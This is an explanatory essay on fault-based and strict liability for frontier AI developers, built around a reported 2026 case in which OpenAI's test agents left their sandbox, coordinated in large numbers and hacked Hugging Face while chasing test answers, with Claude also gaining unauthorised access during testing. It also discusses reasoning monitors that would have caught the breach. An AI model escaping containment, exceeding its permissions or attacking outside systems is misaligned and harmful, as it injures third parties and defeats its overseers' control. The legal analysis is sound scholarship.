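# Blame-based liability and the prevention of collective risks from frontier AI

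## What liability, regulation and collective risk mean

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying whoever suffered it. Most legal systems tie it to blame, so the injured party has to show that someone was careless, broke a rule or acted with a guilty mind. Lawyers now have to apply these rules to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Scholars disagree about how much the rules can reduce the risks, because some of the possible harms are larger than any company could pay for, and others arise from competition among developers rather than from one company's wrongdoing.

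### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out long chains of actions without a person approving each step, and OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. OpenAI intended the models to stay inside closed test environments, but according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were mainly looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

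The intrusion took place over the weekend of July 11 and 12, and Hugging Face made it public on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company did not yet know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI's own security staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed OpenAI's part on July 21. For five days, the public knew who the victim was but had no defendant to identify, until OpenAI came forward.

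OpenAI also allowed an outside review. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They described a coordinated hack lasting several days. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), though the records did not capture all of the activity. But OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. That period excludes late May, when a team inside OpenAI first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The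 most important evidence on whether OpenAI was careless therefore comes from the company itself, which concedes that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face bore the losses that fell outside OpenAI. The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI's own losses were mostly delayed research. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to building better defences. Jacobs reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either.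 Delangue's reasons were partly practical. In a CNN interview summarised in the Russian article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he said that a firm of about 200 people has neither the means nor the wish to fight long lawsuits against the largest developers.

Another party, the non-profit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), did sue. On September 29 it asked a California court to bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation. LASST claims it was itself injured because it diverted work and resources to responding to the incident, Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

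CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, in three incidents during testing. Anthropic attributed them to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. The problem may therefore lie in one company's mistakes or in a way of testing that several companies share. A lawsuit against one developer is much better suited to one company's mistakes than to a shared way of testing.

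### What liability is for

Tort law, which civil law countries usually call delict, is the branch of law that matters most here. It covers civil wrongs for which the injured party can claim compensation. Compensation is its most obvious purpose. If someone else's experiment forces a firm to rebuild its servers, the firm should not have to pay for the work.

Deterrence, by contrast, concerns future harm. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its systems do has a reason to spend money on avoiding that damage, even if no case ever reaches judgment. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) treat deterrence as the main reason to care about tort for frontier AI. They observe that the threat of drawn-out litigation or an expensive settlement can change what a company does.

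A court also judges publicly, on evidence that both sides have contested, whether a named party wronged another. Most viable tort claims end in settlement, where money can change hands without any such judgement. LASST, by contrast, is suing for a court order rather than payment to Hugging Face. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he wants legal mechanisms that tie such harms to "a responsible human" or a company.

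An action can serve some of these purposes without serving all of them. If OpenAI had handed over $100 million of computing power, defenders across the industry would have gained something and OpenAI would have borne the cost, but no court would have ruled on whether it had been careless.

### The main kinds of rule

Under fault-based liability, called negligence in common law, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The duty to take care does not depend on a contract, and in American law a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. The claimant must prove both that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. Departing from safety practices that the rest of the industry follows counts heavily against a defendant.

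A claimant has less to prove when the defendant has breached a statutory duty, because the legislature has already laid down what the defendant must do and the court asks whether it did so. If the statute exists to protect people against the kind of harm that occurred, American courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Finding a statute that fits is difficult, however. Legislators wrote the laws against hacking, which seem the most relevant to the July breach, with human intruders in mind. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that a claimant usually has to show that the defendant meant to break in or knew about it, and a company that was unaware of its agent's actions may have done neither. LASST has tried to satisfy this requirement by alleging that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew or were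 wilfully blind. Fault, breach of a rule and a criminal state of mind are different things to prove, but all these sorts of liability are blame-based because they make payment depend on something the defendant did wrong.

Strict liability drops that condition, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careful. Common law courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. They consider how great the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but note that courts hesitate to add new activities and usually refuse to apply strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold or otherwise released it. The limit on released objects would not have been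 an obstacle in July, since the models responsible were still running on OpenAI's own test systems.

No-fault compensation goes further still, because a fund or an insurer pays the victim and nobody has to establish who was responsible. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) points to vaccine injury programmes as a model that could spare AI cases long disputes over which of many companies in a supply chain was at fault. She also asks who should finance such a fund. Vaccination benefits the public, which helps to justify using public money to compensate the few people it injures. It is less clear why taxpayers should pay for injuries caused by a private technology whose benefits may go mostly to its owners. A fund that charges every developer the same amount regardless of conduct compensates victims but gives developers no reason to be careful.

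### How much care is reasonable

"Reasonable care" needs some content, and the best-known attempt to supply it comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. In its modern form, the Hand formula compares the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the benefit of taking it. The benefit is the reduction in the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the harm, *L*. A defendant owes the precaution if

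*B* < *P* × *L*

and is negligent if it leaves the precaution out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is about to run a test with a 3% chance that its AI agents will break into another company's systems and do $20 million of damage. Live monitoring would cost $200,000 and cut the chance to 1%. That reduction is worth $400,000 (2% of $20 million), which is more than the monitoring costs, so the developer has a duty to monitor. Rebuilding the test environment would cost a further $300,000 and cut the remaining chance from 1% to 0.2%. That reduction is worth only $160,000, so the developer may lawfully skip the rebuild. If the agents break out despite the monitoring, the victim bears the full $20 million loss.

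Under strict liability, a developer that expects to pay for every breach will still buy the monitoring, because it costs $200,000 and saves $400,000 in expected damages, and will still skip the rebuild. But the developer now pays the $20 million if a breach occurs. In this simple case, the choice between the two rules changes who bears the risk that remains after sensible precautions, but not which precautions the developer takes.

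Real cases are harder, because someone has to estimate a number for each letter in the formula. OpenAI already had tools that monitored its agents' written reasoning during many training runs, but it did not use them on the tests involved in the July breach. It later found that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This looks like a low-cost precaution with a large effect, which is what a claimant wants to show. But a court would have to ask what the version available in early July would have caught, and to judge the risk as it looked before the breach.

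For harms that have never occurred, even rough figures may not exist. Tran describes the risks of AI as Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), meaning that nobody can assign them reliable probabilities. A court can still use the formula to identify what to compare, but the comparison becomes a matter of judgement.

A developer cannot avoid liability for negligence just by showing that its competitors test their models in the same way. In a 1932 case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. If several developers share a flawed way of testing, they may all be negligent.

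### Preventive regulation

Liability rules apply after something has gone wrong, and usually only if a victim makes a claim. Preventive (*ex ante*) regulation imposes duties beforehand. A legislature or an agency sets safety standards, officials check whether companies meet them, and a company that does not can be fined even if no one has been harmed. A stricter version is licensing, which requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing certain models.

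Applied to the July breach, such a rule might have required OpenAI to monitor every test of this kind, or to report the unauthorised internet access that its staff saw in May. Neither duty would have depended on Hugging Face noticing an intruder. But the effect of a preventive rule depends on when in a model's life it applies. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gives the federal government up to 30 days to review AI models before their release. The scheme is voluntary, but even a compulsory version would have missed this incident, which involved an unreleased model in an internal test. Delangue pointed this out in an interview reproduced in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), and argued for a different duty, the mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by agents.

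A regulator must decide in advance which precautions are worth having, even though AI companies understand the technology better than it does. A court deciding liability can wait for the facts of a particular case, but by then the harm has happened.

### Four things called collective risk

People use "collective risk" loosely to mean a risk to the public at large or one that arises from the combined conduct of many parties. The term covers at least four separate problems, and liability works far better for some of them than for others.

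One kind is plain harm to third parties. A developer decides to run a test and benefits from the results, while a company with no say in the decision suffers the damage. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. The July breach was mostly of this kind, and tort law suits it well because the victim was identifiable and could put a price on its loss, and there was eventually an identifiable defendant with the money to pay. All 700 agents belonged to one company, so they complicate the case less than it might seem.

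Making the developer pay also cannot remove all of the externality when the harm is too large to compensate. If an AI system caused a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, the damages could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of liability would give it too little reason to take care. Judges also sometimes cap or refuse liability for enormous losses because they consider it unfair.

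Harm caused by many parties poses a separate difficulty, which has little to do with the size of the harm. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm is the obvious defendant, but it is legally unsettled how much responsibility the American developer bears. The parties involved can also be hard to identify. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's AI it was. Some harms, such as a gradual decline in the reliability of public information, build up from the separate conduct of many companies and users, with no single contribution large enough to sue over. The victims of these harms are also scattered, and each has too little at stake to go to court.

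The last is the underprovision of shared goods, such as safety research. If one developer works out how to keep agents reliably inside a test environment and publishes the method, its competitors gain as much as it does and pay nothing. Each developer therefore has a reason to let someone else do the work, and all of them end up with less research than they would like. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Races between developers can have the same structure. Tort law can do little about this because there is usually no wrong to sue over. A company does not injure anyone merely by failing to do research that would benefit its competitors. This makes Delangue's request for $100 million of computing power easier to understand. He was asking for a contribution to defences that everyone could use, which is more than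 a court would normally order a defendant to provide after a break-in.

### Four positions

Defenders of fault-based liability would make developers pay when they have failed to take reasonable care, and let courts decide what care requires as cases arise. Advocates of strict liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, and would add punitive damages (money beyond the victim's loss) so that developers take into account the risk of disasters for which no one could ever collect. A third camp puts preventive regulation first and gives lawsuits a supporting role. Van der Merwe and colleagues belong to this camp, since they would probably choose regulation over tort if they could have only one. Supporters of certification would replace many lawsuits with a safe harbour, or protection from liability, for developers that an approved body has certified as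 meeting its safety standards.

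## The case for basing AI liability on fault

The oldest argument for blame is what Aristotle called corrective justice. A person who wrongs another must make good the loss, regardless of which of them is richer or the better person. Ernest Weinrib's *The Idea of Private Law* (1995) develops this idea and treats the victim's right and the wrongdoer's duty as parts of a single relationship. On this view, even if a public fund paid for all of Hugging Face's repairs, OpenAI would still not have corrected the wrong.

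John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defend a related view, civil recourse theory, in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). They argue that tort law gives anyone who has suffered a legal wrong the power to demand redress from the wrongdoer in court. The victim decides whether to use that power, and Clément Delangue chose not to sue OpenAI. Hugging Face would have had no say if a regulator had fined OpenAI.

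Both theories explain why a wrongdoer should answer to the victim, but they leave open what counts as a wrong. A company that exposes strangers to a serious risk for its own profit might owe them compensation even if it was careful. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, Jacob and Shapira (2022) describe the traditional argument for negligence, that it is unfair to make people pay for harm they caused innocently, but write that moral intuition favours wider use of strict liability. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same conflict in legal doctrine and ordinary moral thought. He believes that justice between the parties is at the core of tort law, but thinks that preventing harm plausibly matters much more when an activity could cause a biological catastrophe. He therefore defends negligence mainly by its consequences.

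### What negligence covers

Most scholars of AI liability have wanted to replace negligence with a stricter rule. Ramakrishnan points out that most of them were writing about systems built for one task, such as driving a car. A frontier model performs many tasks and can injure people in many ways, so negligence suits it because the rule applies to any activity that foreseeably endangers others.

The usual alternative is product liability, under which a company that sells a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, in some cases without proof of carelessness. According to Ramakrishnan, no American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if every state treated software as a product, the rule would generally apply only to things a company sells or distributes commercially. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on its own systems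 in July, so there was no sale. The rule would also leave out models stolen from poorly guarded servers and many models that developers publish for anyone to copy. A model may also work as designed and still be too dangerous to provide to a particular customer. In all of these cases, a developer that failed to take reasonable care could be liable in negligence.

Negligence also has a gap, which Ramakrishnan calls the remedial black-hole problem. American courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a developer carelessly builds an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim, because the agent is not a legal person and the developer had no duty to prevent a purely financial loss. He wants courts to extend the duty of care so that developers must guard against releasing agents that act in ways that would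 be crimes or intentional torts (deliberate civil wrongs, such as fraud) if a person did the same.

Hugging Face might have needed that extension, because a court could class some of the money it spent on replacing credentials and hiring specialists as a purely financial loss. Breaking into another company's computers would be a crime if a person did it, so the wider duty would apply if courts extended it to internal tests as well as releases.

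### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns benefits that a developer cannot charge for. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A court applying negligence could find that offering the lessons was reasonable. Under a fully general strict liability rule, the developer would have to pay simply because its lessons made the theft possible.

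The choice of liability rule can affect what a model does. Suppose a developer is deciding whether its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers are worth $10 million a year, of which the developer earns $1 million and its users get the rest. A few people will use the information to harm themselves, with an expected loss of $2 million a year. Answering therefore leaves society $8 million better off. But a developer that had to pay for every such injury would lose $1 million a year by answering, so it would make the model refuse. Under negligence, a court could find that the benefits justified answering, in which case the developer would not be liable and would have no reason to make the model refuse.

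In the earlier example of monitoring a test, both rules led to the same precautions because the developer bore the whole burden of each one. Here the two rules lead to different decisions because the precaution is refusing to answer, and users bear most of that burden.

Defenders of strict liability, including Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, reply that developers should pay for all the harm they cause and the government should subsidise the benefits they provide to others. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change the decision about medicine. The developer would accept the money and still make the model refuse, because refusing would save the developer $2 million in damages. Only a subsidy tied to those answers would help, and it is hard to see how a government could set one for each of the many things a general-purpose model can do.

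This is a strong argument, but it assumes that courts can weigh the benefits reasonably well. Ramakrishnan accepts that legal costs and mistaken verdicts can also make developers too cautious under negligence. He suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, much as they have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. The more often judges do this, the less victims gain from the wide reach of negligence. He would still hold a developer liable in some misuse cases, for instance if it failed to use readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of a suicidal user's distress.

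He also argues that negligence liability gives a company near insolvency more reason to be careful, and that a court can find that releasing a dangerous model was itself careless. However, Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that courts usually ask narrower questions.

### Bringing internal decisions into the open

Jacob and Shapira begin with the 1990s, when several countries considered changing their medical malpractice laws. Doctors' organisations lobbied for strict liability, even though it would have made it easier for patients to win cases against them. Jacob and Shapira argue that this was because doctors' insurers paid the damages but could not protect their reputations. In a negligence case, lawyers ask whether the doctor could have avoided the injury and how other doctors would have acted. Future patients can learn from a finding of negligence that the doctor fell below the profession's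 standard. They learn much less from a finding of strict liability, because the court needs to establish little more than that the treatment caused the injury.

The same reasoning applies to companies. Bad news damages a company's reputation only if someone uncovers it, enough people hear about it, they believe it and they attribute it to the company's own conduct. Jacob and Shapira argue that litigation can help meet each of these conditions. The claimant pays to uncover the information, but customers, employees and regulators can all use it, and competitors may learn from it too. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) argues that courts spread awareness of new dangers when they spell out what care requires.

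*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, shows what claimants look for. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him. Ramakrishnan reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google's Gemini by one day. It alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI disputes that it was careless. In its formal answer that November, it said it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

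If the estate only had to show that the chatbot contributed to his death, it would have less need to find out how long the testing took. But Ramakrishnan notes that courts award punitive damages for reckless conduct, so claimants have an incentive to look for recklessness even when they do not need to prove it to win. Negligence therefore has a smaller advantage over strict liability than the doctors' example suggests.

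Settlements further reduce the information that lawsuits make public. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a company that offers companion chatbots, agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to young users, so no jury is likely to rule on how either company behaved. Jacob and Shapira propose that judges consider the public value of the information before enforcing a secret settlement.

Reputation is also a less reliable penalty when the victims are not the company's customers. Patients avoid a careless surgeon to protect themselves, but OpenAI's customers have less personal reason to leave because its agents broke into another company. The research that Ramakrishnan cites on reputational penalties concerns corporate offences such as fraud, so it may be a poor guide to how the public reacts to AI accidents. Fear of exposure may also discourage a company from investigating dangers.

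### Proving carelessness when nobody can explain the model

A model's behaviour comes from a vast array of numbers produced by training, not from instructions engineers wrote line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model gave a particular answer. Critics of negligence liability conclude that victims will often be unable to prove what went wrong. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma observes that claimants have rarely succeeded in court against technology companies, and proposes licensing AI engineers as a better way to prevent harm.

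Abraham and Sharkey reply in *Untangling AI Liability* that claimants do not need to explain the model. The standard of reasonable care is objective, so a court compares what the developer did with what a reasonable developer would have done. The relevant evidence is in test results, emails and release decisions, which people can read. This answers the objection in principle, but the developer holds the evidence, and obtaining it is expensive.

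Early signs suggest that claimants can get that far. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the five cases that later settled. Ramakrishnan sees the ruling as some evidence that people harmed by chatbots will be able to find proof of carelessness. He worries that the cost and uncertainty of finding it will lower their settlements and stop some from suing.

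He proposes a behavioural malfunction doctrine to deal with this. Normally, a judge ends a negligence case before it reaches the jury if the claimant has no evidence that the defendant was careless. Under his proposal, the claimant could show instead that the model behaved in a plainly wrong way. Courts might ask whether the behaviour would have been a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, whether it violated clear public expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's intentions.

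Once the claimant had shown this, the case would go to the jury even if the claimant had no expert testimony or internal documents showing that the developer was careless. The jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour, but would not have to. The developer could present its testing records and argue that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, in which the developer loses unless it persuades the jury that it was careful. In both versions, the claimant would still have to prove the injury and its cause.

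A chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself, or assures a psychotic man that his mother is plotting against him, would count as malfunctioning. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems probably would too, since a person who did the same could face criminal charges. A medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis probably would not, because even a carefully built system will sometimes be wrong about difficult cases.

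The proposal depends on Ramakrishnan's inference that if a model behaves that badly, the developer either left out a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Courts already reason this way about some accidents under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless.

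The comparison is imperfect because a carefully run warehouse almost never drops barrels, while a careful developer whose model holds millions of conversations may still miss a rare failure. The inference of negligence is much stronger if a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions for weeks than if it produced one bizarre reply. Ramakrishnan describes a malfunction as powerful but not necessarily conclusive evidence. In the stronger version of his doctrine, the developer loses if any doubt remains, which brings negligence close to strict liability for the worst behaviour.

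The doctrine would also give claimants less reason to investigate, so some of the information that Jacob and Shapira value would be lost. Ramakrishnan accepts this loss because he thinks it is arguably wrong to make someone with a very strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits other people.

### Proving that the carelessness caused the harm

A developer may have been careless without causing the harm. If a jury decides that one week of safety testing was too little, it still has to ask whether longer testing would have revealed the danger, and then whether a safer chatbot would have changed what the user did.

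The malfunction doctrine helps claimants with the question about testing, because a jury that infers a missing precaution can also infer that the precaution would have exposed the problem. It does not help them prove that the model's behaviour caused the injury, which may be very hard after a suicide, which can have many causes, and easier after a computer intrusion, which leaves records. Hugging Face could also have used OpenAI's own finding about what OpenAI's newer monitoring system would have caught, but few claimants will have evidence like that.

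Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument, unsuccessfully, when it claimed that its customer service chatbot was a separate legal entity. AIhub warns that appeals to a system's "autonomous nature" draw attention away from human decisions about its training and permissions. But the California law does not reduce what claimants must prove, and as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains, defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's share of the fault.

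### Finding the wrongdoer among many contributors

In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides a task among thousands of other agents. By the time they finish, he says, no human can easily reconstruct what happened. Several companies may also have helped to build and run the system.

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, suggests tracing the human decisions instead. His 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) sorts these decisions into five layers, described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. The right-hand column below applies the layers to the July breach.

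| Layer | What people decide | The July breach |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should try to achieve | OpenAI wanted the agents to do well on a test of hacking ability |
| Training | Data, design and feedback | OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the activity |
| Deployment | Users, permissions and safeguards | OpenAI used fewer safeguards than in its public products |
| Use | Instructions to the system | Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face |
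| Ongoing care | Monitoring and response to problems | OpenAI staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May |

At each layer, Hilbert would have a court identify whose decision was involved, ask whether that decision caused foreseeable harm that a reasonable alternative could have reduced, and then divide responsibility under ordinary legal rules. A company would not be liable merely for helping to develop the system.

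In the July case, one company made the important decisions at every layer. But in Tran's example of the medical chatbot, the American developer would have chosen the objective and most of the training, while the local firm would have chosen the patients and the safeguards. Hilbert's questions would help a court organise such a case, but they do not produce exact percentages of fault. The patient would still need evidence from both companies.

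Hilbert therefore suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, the law could presume that the company took inadequate care unless the company proves otherwise. This presumption resembles the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's doctrine, but it could apply more widely, because harm can be foreseeable even when the model's behaviour was not plainly wrong.

Dividing the cost among liable parties is another problem. Hilbert points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one party may have to pay the whole cost if the harm cannot be divided. *From Liability Gaps to Liability Overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2026) proposes presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove that they had no duty of care. It also proposes recognising partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem but not to fix it.

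Such rules would make it easier for victims to find someone who can pay, but they fit awkwardly with the moral case for blame. A company that made a small mistake could have to pay for someone else's much larger one. Under Superfund, a company may have to pay even if it was careful.

### Broken statutes and crimes

A claimant has less to prove if the defendant violated a statute, and legislators have begun to write statutes for frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. A missing report is much easier to prove than unreasonable testing, but an injured person would still have to show that the missing report contributed to the injury, which could be difficult. Legislatures can avoid some of the uncertainty by giving victims a statutory right to sue, as California has done for certain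 injuries from companion chatbots. Even then, a statute covers only the dangers legislators thought to include, whereas the duty to take reasonable care also applies to new ones.

Criminal liability adds public condemnation and, for individuals, the possibility of prison. A prosecutor can also act when the victim has neither the money nor the wish to sue, as was the case with Hugging Face.

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that an AI system can carry out the forbidden act, such as entering a protected computer, but has no guilty mind. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later faced charges. Mukherjee and Chang warn that blame can fall on the nearest human regardless of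 how much control that person had.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whose proposal appears in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, propose using a system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. Its goals would help to show what those people intended, its ability to predict consequences would bear on what they could foresee, and its safeguards would help to show how careful they were. Gervais and Nay note that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds either. Such evidence may be good enough for deciding who should pay compensation, but it is a weaker basis for criminal punishment, which is easiest to justify when records show that a particular person knew of the danger and went ahead anyway.

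### One rule or several

Abraham and Sharkey think that familiar principles of tort law can handle many AI harms, but they doubt that one rule will suit all of them. They would use negligence for some harms, product liability or strict liability for others, and new legislation where necessary. Intentional torts could deal with some cases of defamation and invasion of privacy. They argue against treating all AI systems as products, treating all of them as services, or giving all of them immunity.

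Using different liability rules for different kinds of AI harm goes against the common law's movement, over centuries, from many specialised rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care. It is also hard to do in practice for general-purpose models, because the same chatbot might give medical advice, defame a politician and write malicious code. Courts would have to choose a rule for each kind of harm, and lawyers would argue about which category each case belonged to.

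Ramakrishnan is open to product liability for some malfunctions, so he disagrees with Abraham and Sharkey less than it first appears. He wants negligence to remain available wherever the specialised rules do not apply, so that a court that could not decide whether a model was a product could still ask whether its developer had been careful.

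## The case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks that developers would take too many risks under negligence even if courts applied it well. He explained to Daniel Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that the price of an AI product leaves out the risk to people who neither make nor buy it, and who were never asked whether the risk was worth running. Weil therefore wants strict liability, with punitive damages for the risk of disasters too large to compensate.

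Weil first set out this programme in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish a later version, "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", in 2027. In a July 2026 manuscript, "Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms", he argues that negligence cannot deal with the decision to build or release a dangerous model at all. Ramakrishnan quotes that manuscript and disputes it.

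### Why liability and not a tax or a rulebook

Economists usually want whoever creates an externality to pay for it, and a tax is often the simplest way. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares AI with carbon emissions. Governments can estimate how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a tax works better than lawsuits. He expects lawsuits to work better for AI, because it is very hard to estimate how much risk one training run adds, but investigators can often trace an injury to the system that caused it and to its developer.

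Under liability, the government also doesn't need to know how to make AI safe. Weil doubts that anyone, including the developers, knows this yet. If a company thought that releasing a model carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he would want it to wait six months for better tools to examine the model. A regulator can require precautions that already exist, but a company that expects to pay for whatever harm remains has a reason to invent new ones.

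He thinks negligence has the same weakness as regulation here, because a developer can meet the standard of reasonable care by taking well-established precautions. The tugboat case only partly answers this. The court there could name the missing precaution, radios that the owners could have bought, but a court can't do the same for a highly capable model because there is no proven method of making one reliable.

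*Just Strict Liability* also supports strict liability, but on moral grounds. People normally avoid hurting each other by noticing who is nearby and adjusting what they do. Someone who hands a task to dynamite or an algorithm gives up that ability, and on this view the handover is itself a wrong, even if the technology is efficient and rarely hurts anyone. A driver using assistance software would be liable only for negligence, since she can still take over, while the use of a driverless car would be subject to strict liability. Strict liability would seem to apply also to an AI agent that acts without a person approving each step. The argument is broader than Weil's because it covers low-risk systems as well as frontier models, but it supports only compensation, not punitive damages.

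### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil wants courts to apply an existing kind of liability to frontier AI development. In Noema he compares such development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, for which the common law already imposes strict liability. The rule covers only injuries that come from whatever makes the activity dangerous. A tiger's owner is liable if it bites a visitor, however strong the cage was, but a visitor who trips over the tiger's water bowl has to prove negligence.

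American judges decide which activities qualify with help from the Restatements, summaries of the common law that the American Law Institute publishes. The first Restatement looked for serious risks that even the utmost care could not eliminate. The second replaced this with six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how serious the harm would be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
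- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where the defendant carries it on
- whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers

The last factor allowed judges to keep a fault requirement for risky activities that they considered valuable. Under the third Restatement's shorter test, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in "common usage". Common usage was only one of several factors in the second Restatement, but in the third it disqualifies an activity however dangerous it is. Drivers, for example, are liable only for negligence, even though driving kills large numbers of people. According to *Just Strict Liability*, courts have found very few activities abnormally dangerous under the second Restatement, and there is little reason to expect more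 under the third.

Weil has a good argument that the risk remains despite reasonable care, since alignment (getting a system to do what its developers and users intend) is an unsolved problem. The developers can hardly call the danger unforeseeable, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The July breach gives his argument only limited support, because a court might conclude that ordinary care, such as using the monitoring that OpenAI already had, would have stopped the agents.

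Whether an activity is in common usage depends on how a judge describes it. Only a few companies train frontier models, but many people use them. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers catch up, which would make the test harder to meet. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that open-source Chinese models would match Anthropic's newest model at hacking within a year and a half. Oddly, the legal case for strict liability would weaken as more companies became able to cause the harm.

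Another obstacle is that courts are also reluctant to apply the doctrine to dangerous objects that their makers have released. In 1985 an Oregon court refused to apply it to a gun manufacturer because the danger came from misuse of the gun. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to copy is in a similar position. The comparison is weaker when customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

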